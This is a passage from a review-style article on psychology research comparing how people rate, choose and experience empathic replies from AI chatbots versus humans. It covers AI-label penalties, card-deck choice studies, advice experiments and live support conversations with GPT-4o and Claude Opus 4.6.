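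Rubin and colleagues' participants rated a single reply. Kleinert and colleagues tested whether a label would also affect people who were getting to know a partner through a series of questions. As in the disclosure comparison, all the partners' answers had been prepared in advance. Afterwards, the German students rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from separate to almost completely overlapping.

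In the first study, all the students believed their partner was human. When the questions were personal, such as one about their most treasured memory, they felt closer to the partner whose answers an AI had written (4.48 against 3.85). This advantage did not extend to small talk, where the human's answers did better (4.33 against 3.82), though that difference could have been chance.

The second study used only the personal questions and added the AI label. On average, students felt closer to a partner they believed was human (4.17) than to one they believed was an AI (3.72). The published averages imply that, under the AI label, closeness was about 3.7 whether an AI or a human had written the answers. Under the human label, students felt closer after reading the AI's answers than the human's, by about 0.6. Labeling the AI's answers as AI lowered closeness by about 0.7, which left the openly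 AI partner 0.1 behind the openly human one, much as in Yin and colleagues' experiment.

The paper's title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The averages fit this, since the AI's lead of 0.6 almost vanished under the AI label. But the difference between the two leads was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), so the AI's answers may have kept some of their advantage. The study used only six AI-written characters and six human partners for the personal questions, so a few unusually open or reserved ones could have influenced the result.

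Students also wrote less when they were told their partner was an AI, averaging 182 words compared with 198 for a supposed human, although the proportion of self-disclosing language was the same. Those who wrote more felt closer to their partner. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people make less effort with an AI and so feel less close to it, which would mean that their own reduced effort explains part of the label's effect. But feeling closer may equally have led students to write more.

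The AI label must also have seemed odd, because every partner gave a name, an age, a home town and a subject of study, even when students believed they were talking to an AI. Few people want a chatbot to claim a student's life and memories, and one that talked about itself as a chatbot might have faced a smaller or larger penalty. Even so, closeness to the supposed AI rose by about one point during the exchange, nearly as much as closeness to the supposed human.

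### When openly AI replies still win

If an AI reply gains more from its content than it loses from its label, readers should rate it higher than a human reply even when they know an AI wrote it. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 people and found that AI replies were rated higher in every test with true labels.

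Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by GPT-4 and one by a human. They rated the compassion in both replies on a five-point scale and picked the one that answered the account better. In the first experiment, where nobody knew the sources, GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 for compassion and the humans' 3.50. The next two experiments randomly assigned participants to see either no labels or true ones:

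| Human writers | GPT-4's lead in compassion, no labels | GPT-4's lead in compassion, true labels | GPT-4 preferred, no labels | GPT-4 preferred, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people selected for empathy | 0.65 | 0.27 | 68% | 57% |
| Trained crisis responders | 0.83 | 0.38 | 74% | 62% |

True labels cut GPT-4's lead by more than half but did not remove it. In the fourth experiment, all the replies carried true labels, and the 58 participants again rated GPT-4's replies higher than the crisis responders' (3.91 against 3.41). They also found GPT-4's replies more understanding and validating, and its widest lead was on caring (*d* = 1.02).

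That last result may be compatible with Rubin and colleagues' finding that the AI label lowered ratings of shared feeling and care the most. Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked how much a reply expressed concern, comfort or support, and a reader can agree that a text expresses a great deal of concern while knowing that an AI wrote it. A label could also lower ratings of care substantially and still leave the AI's text ahead, if it started far enough ahead.

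These experiments had no false labels, so their results can't be broken down like Yin and colleagues'. GPT-4's lead shrank by 0.38 points, from 0.65 to 0.27, but it is unclear whether the AI label lowered its rating, the human label raised the other reply's, or both.

#### Why the results differ

The raters were third parties, and Yin and colleagues' data suggest that this matters. Bing Chat's text scored higher than human-written text by about *d* = 0.4 when recipients rated how heard they felt, but by *d* = 1.01 when outside readers rated its emotional support. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

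Ovsyannikova and colleagues also showed the two replies side by side. A person's brief reply may look careless next to a full, attentive one, even to someone who would have found it kind on its own. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, each recipient saw a single reply and could compare it only with their own expectations.

One reason GPT-4's success is more impressive is that the human replies came from selected writers. For the first two experiments, ten online workers each answered all ten accounts, and seven graduate students and research assistants ranked the workers for compassion. The researchers used only the top five workers' replies, but discarded none of GPT-4's. Yin and colleagues set a lower standard by comparing Bing Chat with unselected human writers.

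The crisis responders differed less from the selected lay people than their title suggests. They were five volunteers from a Toronto helpline who had trained to support callers by telephone, but here they wrote to nobody in particular. In a further comparison, readers found their replies no more compassionate than those of the lay people. We can infer little from this about how they would do on a call, where they could ask questions and use their voices.

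#### Relationship advice with a weaker penalty

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) used both outside readers and the full set of true and false labels. The readers rated advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. Each reader rated five texts, some by GPT-4 and some by humans, and saw the same label on all of them, so no reader compared texts with different labels.

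In the first experiment, with 641 people, GPT-4's advice scored 4.13 out of 5 for overall quality when labeled as human and 3.91 when labeled as AI, a drop of 0.22. Human-written advice labeled as human scored 3.64, which was 0.49 below GPT-4's advice with the same label and 0.27 below GPT-4's advice labeled as AI. Another group saw no label and gave GPT-4's advice 4.08, close to its score under the human label. The small drop therefore seems to come almost entirely from the AI label lowering ratings, rather than the human label raising them.

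Festor and colleagues conclude that evidence of a bias against AI is limited, but their labels may have been too easy to miss. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 288 of 931 people who could not correctly recall their instructions. In the second, they repeated the label on every page with an icon of a person or a robot. Advice labelled as human then scored 3.91 for overall quality, compared with 3.60 for advice labelled as AI. Readers also saw more shared feeling in the advice labelled as human.

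They also counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.01. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the second experiment would show a label penalty on all four measures, including understanding and care. The penalty is still modest, but the conclusion that it barely exists depends on the stricter threshold.

The choice of texts may also have kept the penalty for the AI label small. The researchers used the 50 GPT-4 texts and the 50 human texts that earlier readers had found most human-sounding, and GPT-4 had written its texts under instructions to seem human. Readers might have more reason to mark down typical chatbot advice when it is labeled as AI.

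The experiments with true and false labels split up as follows:

| Study | Measure | Content advantage | Label penalty on AI text | Openly AI minus openly human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Feeling heard, 1 to 7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness, nine pictures | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Overall quality, 1 to 5 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

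The rows use different scales, so they can be compared only on how the label penalty balances against the content advantage. In the first two rows, participants rated a reply to themselves or a partner they had been writing to, and the penalty cancelled the advantage. In the last row, as in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, outside readers judged help for someone else, and the AI stayed ahead. Festor and colleagues did not show the texts side by side, so direct comparison can't be the only reason that AI replies rate higher under true labels. A more promising explanation is that the raters were outsiders to the problem, but no study here gave the same labelled replies to both recipients and outsiders.

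AI-drafted replies also kept their lead in health care. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, participants preferred them to human-drafted replies whatever the researchers disclosed about the author, by about 0.3 points out of 5 for satisfaction and 0.43 for feeling cared for. However, people who write to a clinic often want a clear answer about a symptom, and may care less about who writes it than people who have confided a family quarrel do.

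### The average advantage in short replies

Shi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of comparisons between short empathic replies by AI and by humans, which found an average AI advantage of *d* = 0.55. The figure probably comes from the work behind *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Desmond Ong and colleagues. An abstract by Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and others describes meta-analyses of recent studies on how people perceive empathic replies. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Ong and colleagues call the higher ratings for AI replies the "AI advantage".

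The review separates the effect of the AI's language from the effect of believing that an AI wrote it. If 0.55 measures only the effect of the language, subtracting a typical label penalty gives an estimate of how far ahead an openly AI reply would be. The penalty was 0.34 in Rubin and colleagues' basic experiment and 0.47 in Zhao's replication, which would leave a lead of about 0.1 to 0.2. This small lead lies between the tie that Yin and colleagues found and the clear wins that Ovsyannikova and colleagues found.

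The subtraction is rough because the average and the penalties come from different people and texts. The average also depends on who the researchers recruited to write the human replies.

### Waiting for a human

Rubin and colleagues also offered participants a choice between an immediate response from an AI and a later one from a human. Scimex reports that people were willing to wait longer for the human. Across the studies that offered a choice, participants consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement.

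Someone who turns down an immediate reply to wait for the one they prefer has to go without comfort in the meantime, which is easier in an online study than in a crisis.

The label penalty alone does not explain this choice. At most, it lowers the rating of an AI reply to about that of a human one, as it did for the recipients in Yin and colleagues' experiment, and equal ratings would give nobody a reason to wait. People may expect the AI's reply to be worse than they would judge it after reading it. They may also want something from a human that a rating of the reply does not measure, such as knowing that another person spent time on their trouble.

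## Whom people choose before they see the reply

Choosing between a human's reply and an AI's is stronger evidence of preference than a survey answer, because people who pick the human get the human's reply and give up the AI's. Someone who says in a survey that she would want a human to answer may be saying what sounds respectable, since she won't have to read the reply.

Choosing a source and judging a text can also give different results outside personal troubles. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates people who must decide whether to accept advice from bystanders who only evaluate it. Those who had to decide generally preferred human advice, while the bystanders had no significant preference. That preference for human advice was weaker when the decision had little to do with the person making it.

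### One trial with two decks

Wenger and colleagues let people choose between two decks of cards, one labelled "HUMAN" and the other "AI". On each trial, participants read about a misfortune and imagined that it had happened to them. In one scenario, they are on their way to finally tell their father how much they care about him, but they find an ambulance at the house and learn that he has died in his sleep. Participants wrote three words for what they felt, to draw them into the situation, and then picked a deck.

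A reply from the source they had picked appeared at once. The labels were always true, and the computer drew the reply at random from five written for that misfortune, either by research assistants or by GPT-4o. Participants then rated the reply on six statements, such as whether it was compassionate and whether they felt comforted by it or connected to the responder. In the first study they did this 20 times, with a new misfortune each time. In half of the trials they were told that the reply would share their feelings, and in the other half that it would express warm concern.

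*Do people want empathy from AI?*, a post about the research, explains that the benefits and dangers of AI empathy depend on whether people turn to AI at all. Its example is an academic whose paper has just been rejected. She is embarrassed to tell her colleagues and doubts that anyone else would understand, so she tells ChatGPT. The decks remove embarrassment as a reason to avoid people, because the human writer is a stranger who never learns who read the reply. But because the writer is not a friend, the decks also remove the main reason to prefer people.

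### A consistent but modest preference

Participants chose the human more often than the AI in all four studies, and rated the AI's replies higher in all four:

| | Participants | Choices each | Share of choices for the human | AI's lead in ratings, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 152 online workers | 20 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Study 2 | 196 students | 20 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| Study 3 | 195 students | 16 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
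| Study 4 | 148 online workers | 6 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The lead in Study 1 combines all six ratings, and the others are for how empathic the reply was. The leads for feeling heard were almost the same as those for empathy, at 0.84, 0.21 and 0.26 in Studies 2 to 4. Wenger and colleagues call this combination of choices and ratings the "AI empathy choice paradox".

The preference for a human is much weaker here than in Howe and colleagues' surveys, where 77% and 85% wanted a human to answer their own dilemma. With the decks, people chose the AI about 40% of the time. Part of the difference arises because the surveys counted people, while the deck figure counts choices. Somebody who slightly prefers a human will say "human" when asked once, but may pick the AI several times in 20 trials. Repeating the choice also encourages people to try both decks out of curiosity or boredom, which moves the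 share closer to 50%.

In the first three studies, participants saw a reply after every choice, so only their first choice was uninformed. By the tenth trial of Study 2, a typical student had read several replies from each deck and liked the AI's better, yet could still choose the human. The averages don't show whether people chose the AI more often over time. But in Study 4, participants made all their choices before reading any replies, and they chose the human about as often as in the earlier studies. If reading the replies had changed many minds, the difference would probably have been larger, though Study 4 differed in other ways too.

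### How many people mostly choose the AI

Exactly a quarter of the participants in Study 1 picked the AI on most trials, and about a quarter did in Study 4. It is tempting to see them as a distinct group who prefer AI, but some people would end up there by chance. Suppose everyone has the same probability *p* of picking the human each time. The probability that someone picks the human exactly *k* times in *n* trials is then

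P(k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange *k* human picks among *n* trials. With *p* = 0.571 and *n* = 20, adding up the probabilities for nine or fewer human picks gives 19%. The last column below shows the same calculation for each study:

| | Mostly human | Even split | Mostly AI | Mostly AI if everyone had the same inclination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 61% | 14% | 25% | 19% |
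| Study 2 | 69% | 14% | 16% | 18% |
| Study 3 | 72% | 16% | 11% | 11% |
| Study 4 | 48% | 26% | 26% | 20% |

In Studies 2 and 3, about as many students mostly chose the AI as would be expected by chance. In their own analysis of Study 2, Wenger and colleagues found no reliable differences between individual students. Among the online workers in Studies 1 and 4, more people mostly chose the AI than would be expected by chance, so some probably did lean towards it. But many of the quarter who mostly chose the AI may have had the same mild preference for a human as everyone else.

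The calculation could also hide real differences because it treats every pick as independent. Someone who deliberately switches between the decks will look undecided even if she has a firm favourite.

### Better human replies

Between Studies 2 and 3, the AI's lead in empathy ratings shrank from 0.83 points to 0.18. The participants in both were undergraduates at a large public university, so a difference in participants is unlikely to explain the drop. The main change was that the research assistants wrote the human replies in Study 2, while Study 3 used replies from the selected writers and crisis responders in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments.

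The better human replies are the most likely reason for the AI's smaller lead, but other explanations are possible because the situations and the AI's replies were also new, and half of the situations were now happy ones. Wenger and colleagues suggest that the better human replies may also explain why the human's share of choices was highest in Study 3, at 62.1%. The AI had no reliable lead over good human replies in how authentic the reply felt or how connected people felt to the responder.

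Ovsyannikova and colleagues' readers rated the AI further ahead of these writers, even when the replies were correctly labelled and although the rating scale was shorter. But those readers compared replies to someone else's trouble side by side, while Wenger and colleagues' participants read one reply at a time, from a source they had asked for, and imagined that the trouble was their own. The rating questions also differed, but the comparison suggests that the AI's lead depends on how people encounter the replies as well as on who wrote them.

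In further analyses, Wenger and colleagues found that the AI's lead was greater for emotional suffering than for physical suffering. It was also greater when replies were meant to express concern than when they were meant to share the person's feelings.

### Choices about people's own troubles

Picking a deck after an imagined bereavement has few consequences because the participant doesn't need comforting. In Study 4, participants instead described six situations from their own lives in which they would have liked an empathic reply. They wrote about one good and one bad experience each from work, relationships, and personal goals or struggles. After each description, they chose whether a human or an AI should reply. They knew beforehand that they would receive replies to two of the six, from the sources they had chosen.

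For each participant, Wenger and colleagues then picked one situation for which the participant had chosen a human and one for which they had chosen the AI. GPT-4o replied to the second, and an online worker replied to the first. Each worker wrote to only one participant, so that nobody had to comfort many people. The researchers gave the workers and GPT-4o the same instruction to express warmth and care and to share in the experience. About eight hours after the first part began, they invited participants back to read and rate the replies, and 140 of the 148 returned.

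This study is closest to the case of the woman who quarrelled with her brother. She would have written about the quarrel, asked for a human or an AI, and received an answer to what she had written. People chose the human 58.4% of the time, so the preference for humans in the earlier studies did not depend on the troubles being imaginary.

The AI's replies again scored higher, by 0.26 points for both empathy and feeling heard. That lead is far smaller than in Studies 1 and 2, although these human writers were ordinary online workers who had not been selected for skill. So human replies can come close to the AI's even when the writers are not carefully selected. People may write better when they answer one real person, or readers may rate someone more generously for replying to their own problem.

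The delay also removed one of AI's main attractions, since both replies came hours later and a chatbot normally answers within seconds. More people might have chosen the AI if its reply had been immediate, although Rubin and colleagues' participants were willing to wait for a human.

### Ratings only of replies that people asked for

In all four studies, participants rated only replies from the source they had picked. The ratings therefore show only how people judge a source they wanted, not how good each source is overall.

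Suppose the woman would rate any reply about her job a 6 and any reply about her family a 5, whoever wrote it. If she sends her work troubles to the AI and her family troubles to a human, the AI will score a point higher even though its replies are no better. Wenger and colleagues compared ratings given by the same person, which accounts for some people rating more generously than others, and adjusted for other influences they considered relevant. But they could not observe how people would have rated the replies they turned down.

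The problem is worst in Study 4. Someone who chose a human five times and the AI once always received an AI reply to that one situation, presumably the one she thought best suited to an AI. People who never chose the AI did not rate any of its replies, though they may be the ones who would have liked them least. The statistics for the comparison imply that it includes 119 of the 140 people who came back, those who rated one reply from each source. In Study 3, 13 of the 195 students never picked the AI.

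Researchers can remove this selection by asking people whom they want and then assigning the source at random. Shi and colleagues did this with live conversations. Most people chose the AI, and only those who had chosen it rated its support as better than a human's.

### Which replies seem to take more effort

Some critics of AI empathy argue that sympathy is valuable partly because it takes time and effort. A friend who spends an hour writing a careful letter shows that the recipient matters to her, whereas a chatbot can produce the same words without effort. If readers think this way, they should see more effort in human replies and value them for it.

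Wenger and colleagues' participants valued effort and saw more of it in the AI's replies. On a five-point scale, they rated the AI's effort higher by 0.61 points in Study 1, 0.78 in Study 2, 0.32 in Study 3 and 0.23 in Study 4. They may have forgotten that an AI does not labor over a paragraph. Or they may have found the question odd when applied to a machine, and instead estimated how hard a person would have had to work to write the same text.

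They may also have judged the human replies correctly. In Study 1, each research assistant wrote 40 replies, two for each misfortune, and probably not all of them were heartfelt. The AI's lead in effort was smaller in Study 3, where the writers were better, and in Study 4, where each writer wrote only one reply.

Empathy ratings rose more with apparent effort when the reply came from a person. In Study 2, each extra point of apparent effort went with an empathy rating one point higher for human replies and 0.59 points higher for AI replies. The difference was smaller in Study 3 (0.78 against 0.62). It was large in Study 4 (0.95 against 0.49), but with so few ratings it could have been chance. A person therefore seems to gain more than an AI from appearing to try hard. But these are correlations, and readers who were moved by a reply may have concluded that its author had worked on it.

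On average, people thought the AI had made more effort than the human, so perceived effort does not explain why they chose the human. In Study 1, participants who saw relatively more effort in the human replies picked the human deck slightly more often. But they rated effort only after finishing each set of ten trials, so they may have credited the source they already favoured with more effort.

### Doubting the adviser but accepting the advice

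People can distrust an AI as an adviser without rating its advice lower. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) showed this in four experiments with 3,308 Americans and an early version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5.

In one experiment, 501 people picked the personal challenge that mattered most to them from a list that included saving money, exercising more, eating better and quitting smoking. They then read ChatGPT's advice on it, but only half were told an AI had written it. Those who were told rated the author's competence at 5.24 out of 7, compared with 5.67 among those who were not (*d* of about 0.4). The two groups rated the advice itself practically the same, and the data rule out even a small difference. The results were similar when the researchers randomly assigned challenges to another 800 people.

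Böhm and colleagues also found no drop in people's intention to follow the advice, but their data are too imprecise to rule out a small one. Read literally, one sentence in their methods means that even the participants who learned the author's identity rated the advice before they knew it, in which case the label could not have affected their ratings. That contradicts the rest of the description, so it is probably a mistake.

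Another of the experiments included human experts, who gave advice on public problems such as global warming and fake news. When readers did not know the author, they rated ChatGPT and the experts as about equally competent (5.35 and 5.32). When they knew, ChatGPT's rating was lower, at 4.95, and the experts' was 5.47.

These results resemble Yin and colleagues' finding that an AI label lowers ratings of the responder more than ratings of the text. They fit less well with Osborne and Bailey's experiment, in which the label also lowered the rated quality of dating advice. The topic may matter, since dating advice may seem to require personal experience, while advice on saving money is much the same whoever gives it.

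### Whether a good experience changes the choice

Howe and colleagues suggested that more people would take a dilemma to ChatGPT if they knew that it had written the reply they preferred. Böhm and colleagues' last experiment tested a version of this idea. In it, 1,004 people read two recommendations on how to tackle fake news, one by ChatGPT and one by a human expert. Without knowing who had written each, they rated ChatGPT's higher on average (5.42 against 5.01). The researchers then told half of them who had written which. Everyone then chose between a human expert and an AI for advice on a different public problem.

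Of those who had learned who wrote the advice, 32% chose the AI, compared with 23% of those who had not. Finding out that they had liked an AI's advice therefore made some difference, but about two-thirds still wanted the human.

The change came from people who had rated the AI's advice higher. Among those who had learned who wrote each text, every point by which they had rated the AI's text higher roughly doubled the odds that they would choose an AI. Those who had rated both texts equally were no more likely to choose an AI than people who had not learned who wrote them. A one-point lead would raise the chance of choosing the AI from that 23% to about 37%, and the lead would have to reach about 1.75 points before the AI became the more likely choice. Few AI texts in these comparisons have led by that much.

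The experiment is only a partial test of how people choose a source. Böhm and colleagues do not describe giving people any advice after they chose, so the choice may have had no more consequence than a survey answer. The human was also an expert, and the problems were public ones. Good experience with advice on fake news might do little to persuade the woman to discuss her brother with a chatbot.

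### Paying for advice in economic games

In another experiment, people chose an adviser with money at stake. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, offered advice on social dilemmas in the economists' sense. Babin and Chauhan's 2024 appendix to *Chatbot or Humanaut?* sets out three games, played for tokens worth one US cent each:

- In the stag hunt, each of two players picks Blue or Yellow. Yellow always pays 50 tokens. Blue pays 100 if both pick it and nothing if only one does, so it is the better bet only for someone who thinks the other is more likely than not to pick it too.
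- In the public goods game, each player has 100 tokens and decides how many to put into a common fund, which grows by half and is then split equally. Every token a player puts in returns only 0.75 to that player. If both keep everything, they end with 100 each, and if both give everything, they end with 150.
- In the dictator game, one player divides 100 tokens, and the other has to accept the division.

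Before each game, some players chose between advice from a person who had just played and advice from a chatbot. Others could buy advice, at 5 tokens for one piece, 9 for two and 12 for three, or go without. The rest received unlabeled advice from a random source.

Players preferred human advice and were more willing to buy it than chatbot advice at the same price. The sums were tiny, but a player who spent five cents on a stranger's opinion gave up real money, unlike someone who only states a preference in a survey.

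Players had a sensible reason to want the human's advice in these games. Earnings in the stag hunt depend on what another participant does, and the views of someone who has just played are evidence of how other participants think. If she writes that Blue is the obvious choice, others may well think so too. A chatbot can't offer this kind of evidence, and much of its advice was general. It told players to consider their tolerance for risk and said that the game had no definitively correct strategy. It also wrongly stated that the public goods game is in equilibrium whenever everybody contributes the same amount, when each player can always earn more by contributing less.

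Both kinds of advice made players more cooperative, but human advice had a larger effect. Babin and Chauhan report that human advice raised the probability of choosing the cooperative option in the stag hunt by 14%, contributions to the common fund by 19% and gifts in the dictator game by 8%. Where players picked their own adviser, part of the effect may be due to cooperative people choosing human advice more often, perhaps because they are more interested in what others think. The human advice was also more specific and appealed more to social norms, while the chatbot's focused on risk and strategy.

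Differences in content may also explain why Maier and colleagues found no such effect when they assigned people to discuss a charitable gift with ChatGPT or another participant. When advisers named an amount, ChatGPT and the humans recommended almost the same one, £36.70 and £35.90 respectively. People then gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT's suggestion seems to have come partly from the conversation, because when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times.

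## Live conversations with a human or an AI, and later choices

In the card-deck studies by Wenger and colleagues, people rated only the source they had picked. Shi and colleagues asked people which partner they wanted but then assigned one at random, so only some got their choice. Each person also had a live conversation instead of receiving a single reply, so the partner could respond to what the person said next.

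### Most people preferred an AI to a stranger

In the first three studies, participants thought of a significant emotional experience from the past month and described it in four or five sentences. The experience could be happy or unhappy, so not everyone was describing a trouble. The researchers told them that they would have a short text conversation about it with either another participant or an AI, and asked which they would prefer. Most people preferred the AI:

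| | When | Participants | Preferred the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | March 2025 | 229 | 75.5% |
| Study 2 | September to October 2025 | 842 | 69.6% |
| Study 3 | March to April 2026 | 823 | 63.2% |

The drop between Studies 2 and 3 is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. Both studies recruited people from the same platform and asked the same questions, but they were six months apart and used different chatbots. The change of chatbot might have contributed to the drop, and so might something else that changed over those months.

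In Study 1, participants received a written response from their chosen source a few days later, rather than having a conversation. GPT-4o wrote the AI's responses, and the paper's first author wrote all the human ones. In Studies 2 and 3, people had a conversation, but their preference did not decide whom they talked to. The researchers only asked whom they would pick if they could choose, so the answers are stated preferences, although people gave them just before a real conversation.

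In the card-deck studies, by contrast, participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time. Shi and colleagues suggest that people worry more about a stranger's judgement when they expect a conversation than when they expect a single reply. That fits most of the deck studies, in which the human writers never learned anything about the reader. But in the last one, an online worker read what participants had written about their own lives, and participants still chose the human most of the time. Worry about judgement could therefore explain the whole difference only if a live chat felt considerably more exposing than a written exchange.

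### What people expected from each listener

Participants also rated 14 statements about what sharing the experience with each partner would be like, such as "I will feel understood" and "I will be concerned about my impression". The researchers grouped the answers into emotional support, freedom from judgement, confidentiality and advice. On average, people expected more emotional support from a human (*d* = 0.43) but also more judgement (*d* = 0.71).

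*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on chatbots and relationships, describes a study that found a similar belief about judgement. People who read an advertisement for a companion app rated the companion as more available and less judgemental when the advertisement presented it as an AI than when the advertisement presented it as human.

The averages in Shi and colleagues' studies combine two groups with very different expectations. The table shows which partner people rated higher before the conversation, and by how many points on a seven-point scale:

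| | Everyone | People who preferred the AI | People who preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Human, by 0.79 | Human, by 0.10 | Human, by 2.24 |
| Freedom from judgement | AI, by 1.32 | AI, by 1.93 | No clear difference |
| Confidentiality | AI, by 0.39 | AI, by 1.04 | Human, by 0.97 |
| Advice | No clear difference | AI, by 0.63 | Human, by 1.26 |

People who preferred the AI expected almost as much support from it as from a human, and much less judgement. People who preferred the human expected much more support from a human than from the AI, and no more judgement. Few people therefore seem to have faced a hard choice between more support from a human and less judgement from an AI, because most expected one partner to be better or about equal on nearly everything.

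Some participants may have adjusted their ratings to justify a preference they already had. Study 1 would have encouraged this because participants gave their preference before their beliefs. The researchers reversed the order in Studies 2 and 3, and the pattern remained. But participants who had already decided against chatbots could still have rated them poorly before being asked to choose.

### Predicting a choice from beliefs

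Shi and colleagues used the four beliefs to predict who would prefer the human. For each belief, they subtracted a person's rating of the AI from her rating of the human. They then fitted a logistic regression, a model that turns such gaps into a probability:

log odds of preferring the human = constant + 1.18 × support + 0.81 × freedom from judgement + 0.34 × advice + 0.30 × confidentiality.

Each coefficient is the amount the log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) rise when one gap grows by one unit and the others stay the same. Before using the model, we need to know whether a unit is one point on the seven-point scale or one standard deviation.

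The table of coefficients gives no units, but another result in the paper suggests they are standard deviations. The researchers report a coefficient of 0.51 for the effect of the assigned partner on people's later choices. The percentages behind that result give an odds ratio of about 2.8, which has a natural logarithm of 1.03. An assignment that splits people roughly in half has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and 1.03 × 0.5 is about 0.51. The researchers evidently standardised that predictor, and very likely standardised the beliefs too. If so, one unit of the support gap is 1.84 points on the scale, and one unit of the judgement gap is 1.86 points.

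Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her brother is equally likely to prefer a human stranger or an AI. Another woman has the same beliefs, except that her support gap is one standard deviation more in the human's favour. Her log odds of preferring the human are 1.18, so her odds are e^1.18 = 3.25, and the chance that she prefers the human is 3.25 / 4.25 = 76%.

If she also expects the human to be one standard deviation more judgemental, her log odds fall to 1.18 − 0.81 = 0.37. That gives odds of 1.45, or a 59% chance that she prefers the human. Measured in log odds, expecting more judgement cancels about two-thirds of the effect of expecting more support.

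If the gap in support is one scale point larger and everything else is unchanged, the first woman's chance of preferring the human rises from 50% to about 66%. Mistaking the units would put the figure at 76% and exaggerate the effect of beliefs.

The same arithmetic shows that the average beliefs do not explain why about two-thirds of people preferred the AI. Expecting more support from a human adds 0.43 × 1.18 = 0.51 to the average person's log odds of preferring the human. Expecting more judgement subtracts 0.71 × 0.81 = 0.58, so the two nearly cancel out. Differences in advice and confidentiality add very little. Someone who rated both partners equally would therefore probably still have leaned towards the AI. They might have been curious about the chatbot or reluctant to burden a stranger, which none of the four beliefs covers directly.

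### Five minutes with an assigned partner

In Studies 2 and 3, the researchers randomly assigned people to a human or an AI and told them truthfully which one they had. The AI was GPT-4o in Study 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Study 3, and its instructions matched those for the human listeners.

Human listeners wrote about 15 words per message, and the AI wrote about 57. The people sharing their experiences also wrote more to the AI (29 words per message) than to a human (21), unlike in Laban and colleagues' laboratory experiments, where people did not say more to the machine. But they may have written more because the AI's messages were longer, and the extra words did not necessarily reveal anything more private.

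The assignment was not perfectly random. If the software could not find a human partner within three minutes, it moved the person to the AI group before telling them whom they would meet. In Study 2, a technical error also sent all 50 people in one batch to the AI, so the researchers excluded some of them at random and recruited more people for the human group.

They also excluded conversations in which the partner dropped out, someone reported technical problems, or either person sent fewer than three messages. These problems were more common with human partners. If the excluded human conversations were mostly bad, the exclusions made human listeners look better than they were. Shi and colleagues report that including everyone who had talked to their assigned partner did not substantially change the results.

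### Better ratings from people who had wanted the AI

After the exclusions, 944 people rated their conversations. Among those who had wanted an AI, people who got one rated the conversation higher than people who got a human, by 0.72 points for empathy, 1.09 for enjoyment, 1.15 for wanting to continue and 1.22 for satisfaction. People who wanted and got an AI also gave higher ratings than people who wanted and got a human, by similar amounts.

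People who had wanted a human but got an AI did not rate it clearly higher than a human for empathy, enjoyment or wanting to continue. Shi and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes mainly from people who already prefer an AI. If earlier experiments had many such people in their samples, their average ratings for AI would be high even if everyone else found it no better than a human.

Satisfaction was a small exception. People who had wanted a human were 0.52 points more satisfied with an AI than with a human, though the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the two studies. It was less than half the AI's 1.22-point lead among people who had wanted an AI, so the AI's advantage on satisfaction seems to shrink, but not disappear, among people who had wanted a human. Only 328 of the 944 people had wanted a human, so small advantages on the other measures could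 also have gone undetected.

The AI's replies do not seem to explain the difference. The researchers had a language model score them for empathy, and the scores did not differ between people who had wanted an AI and people who had wanted a human. The scoring covered only empathy, so the conversations may have differed in other ways. For example, someone who had hoped for a person might have told the AI less.

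#### Getting one's wish or liking AI

Shi and colleagues expected people to have a better experience when they got the partner they had chosen, whether that was a human or an AI. On average they did, but the whole effect came from people who talked to an AI. Those who talked to a human gave similar ratings whether or not they had chosen one.

People who had wanted an AI but got a human were not noticeably less satisfied than people who had asked for a human, which suggests that getting one's wish was not what mattered. It seems more likely that people who preferred an AI already thought well of it and went on to enjoy talking to it. The researchers assigned the partner at random but could not assign the preference, so persuading a sceptic to pick a chatbot would not necessarily make her enjoy it more.

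This also limits what we can infer from "only when chosen" in the paper's title. Letting people choose is probably a good way to find those who will like an AI's support, but the experiments do not show that choosing makes the support feel better.

### How the conversation changed people's expectations

Even people who had wanted to talk to a human thought more highly of AI after talking to one. Across everyone who talked to an AI, people rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected to (*d* = 0.91), and its freedom from judgement 0.52 points higher (*d* = 0.50). Those who had wanted a human began with low expectations of the AI's support, but after five minutes their ratings of it were about as high as the ratings that people who had wanted an AI had expected to give.

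Human listeners were much less judgemental than people had feared, by 1.23 points (*d* = 1.02). But overall they were no more supportive than people had expected, and people who had wanted a human received 0.69 points less support than they had hoped for.

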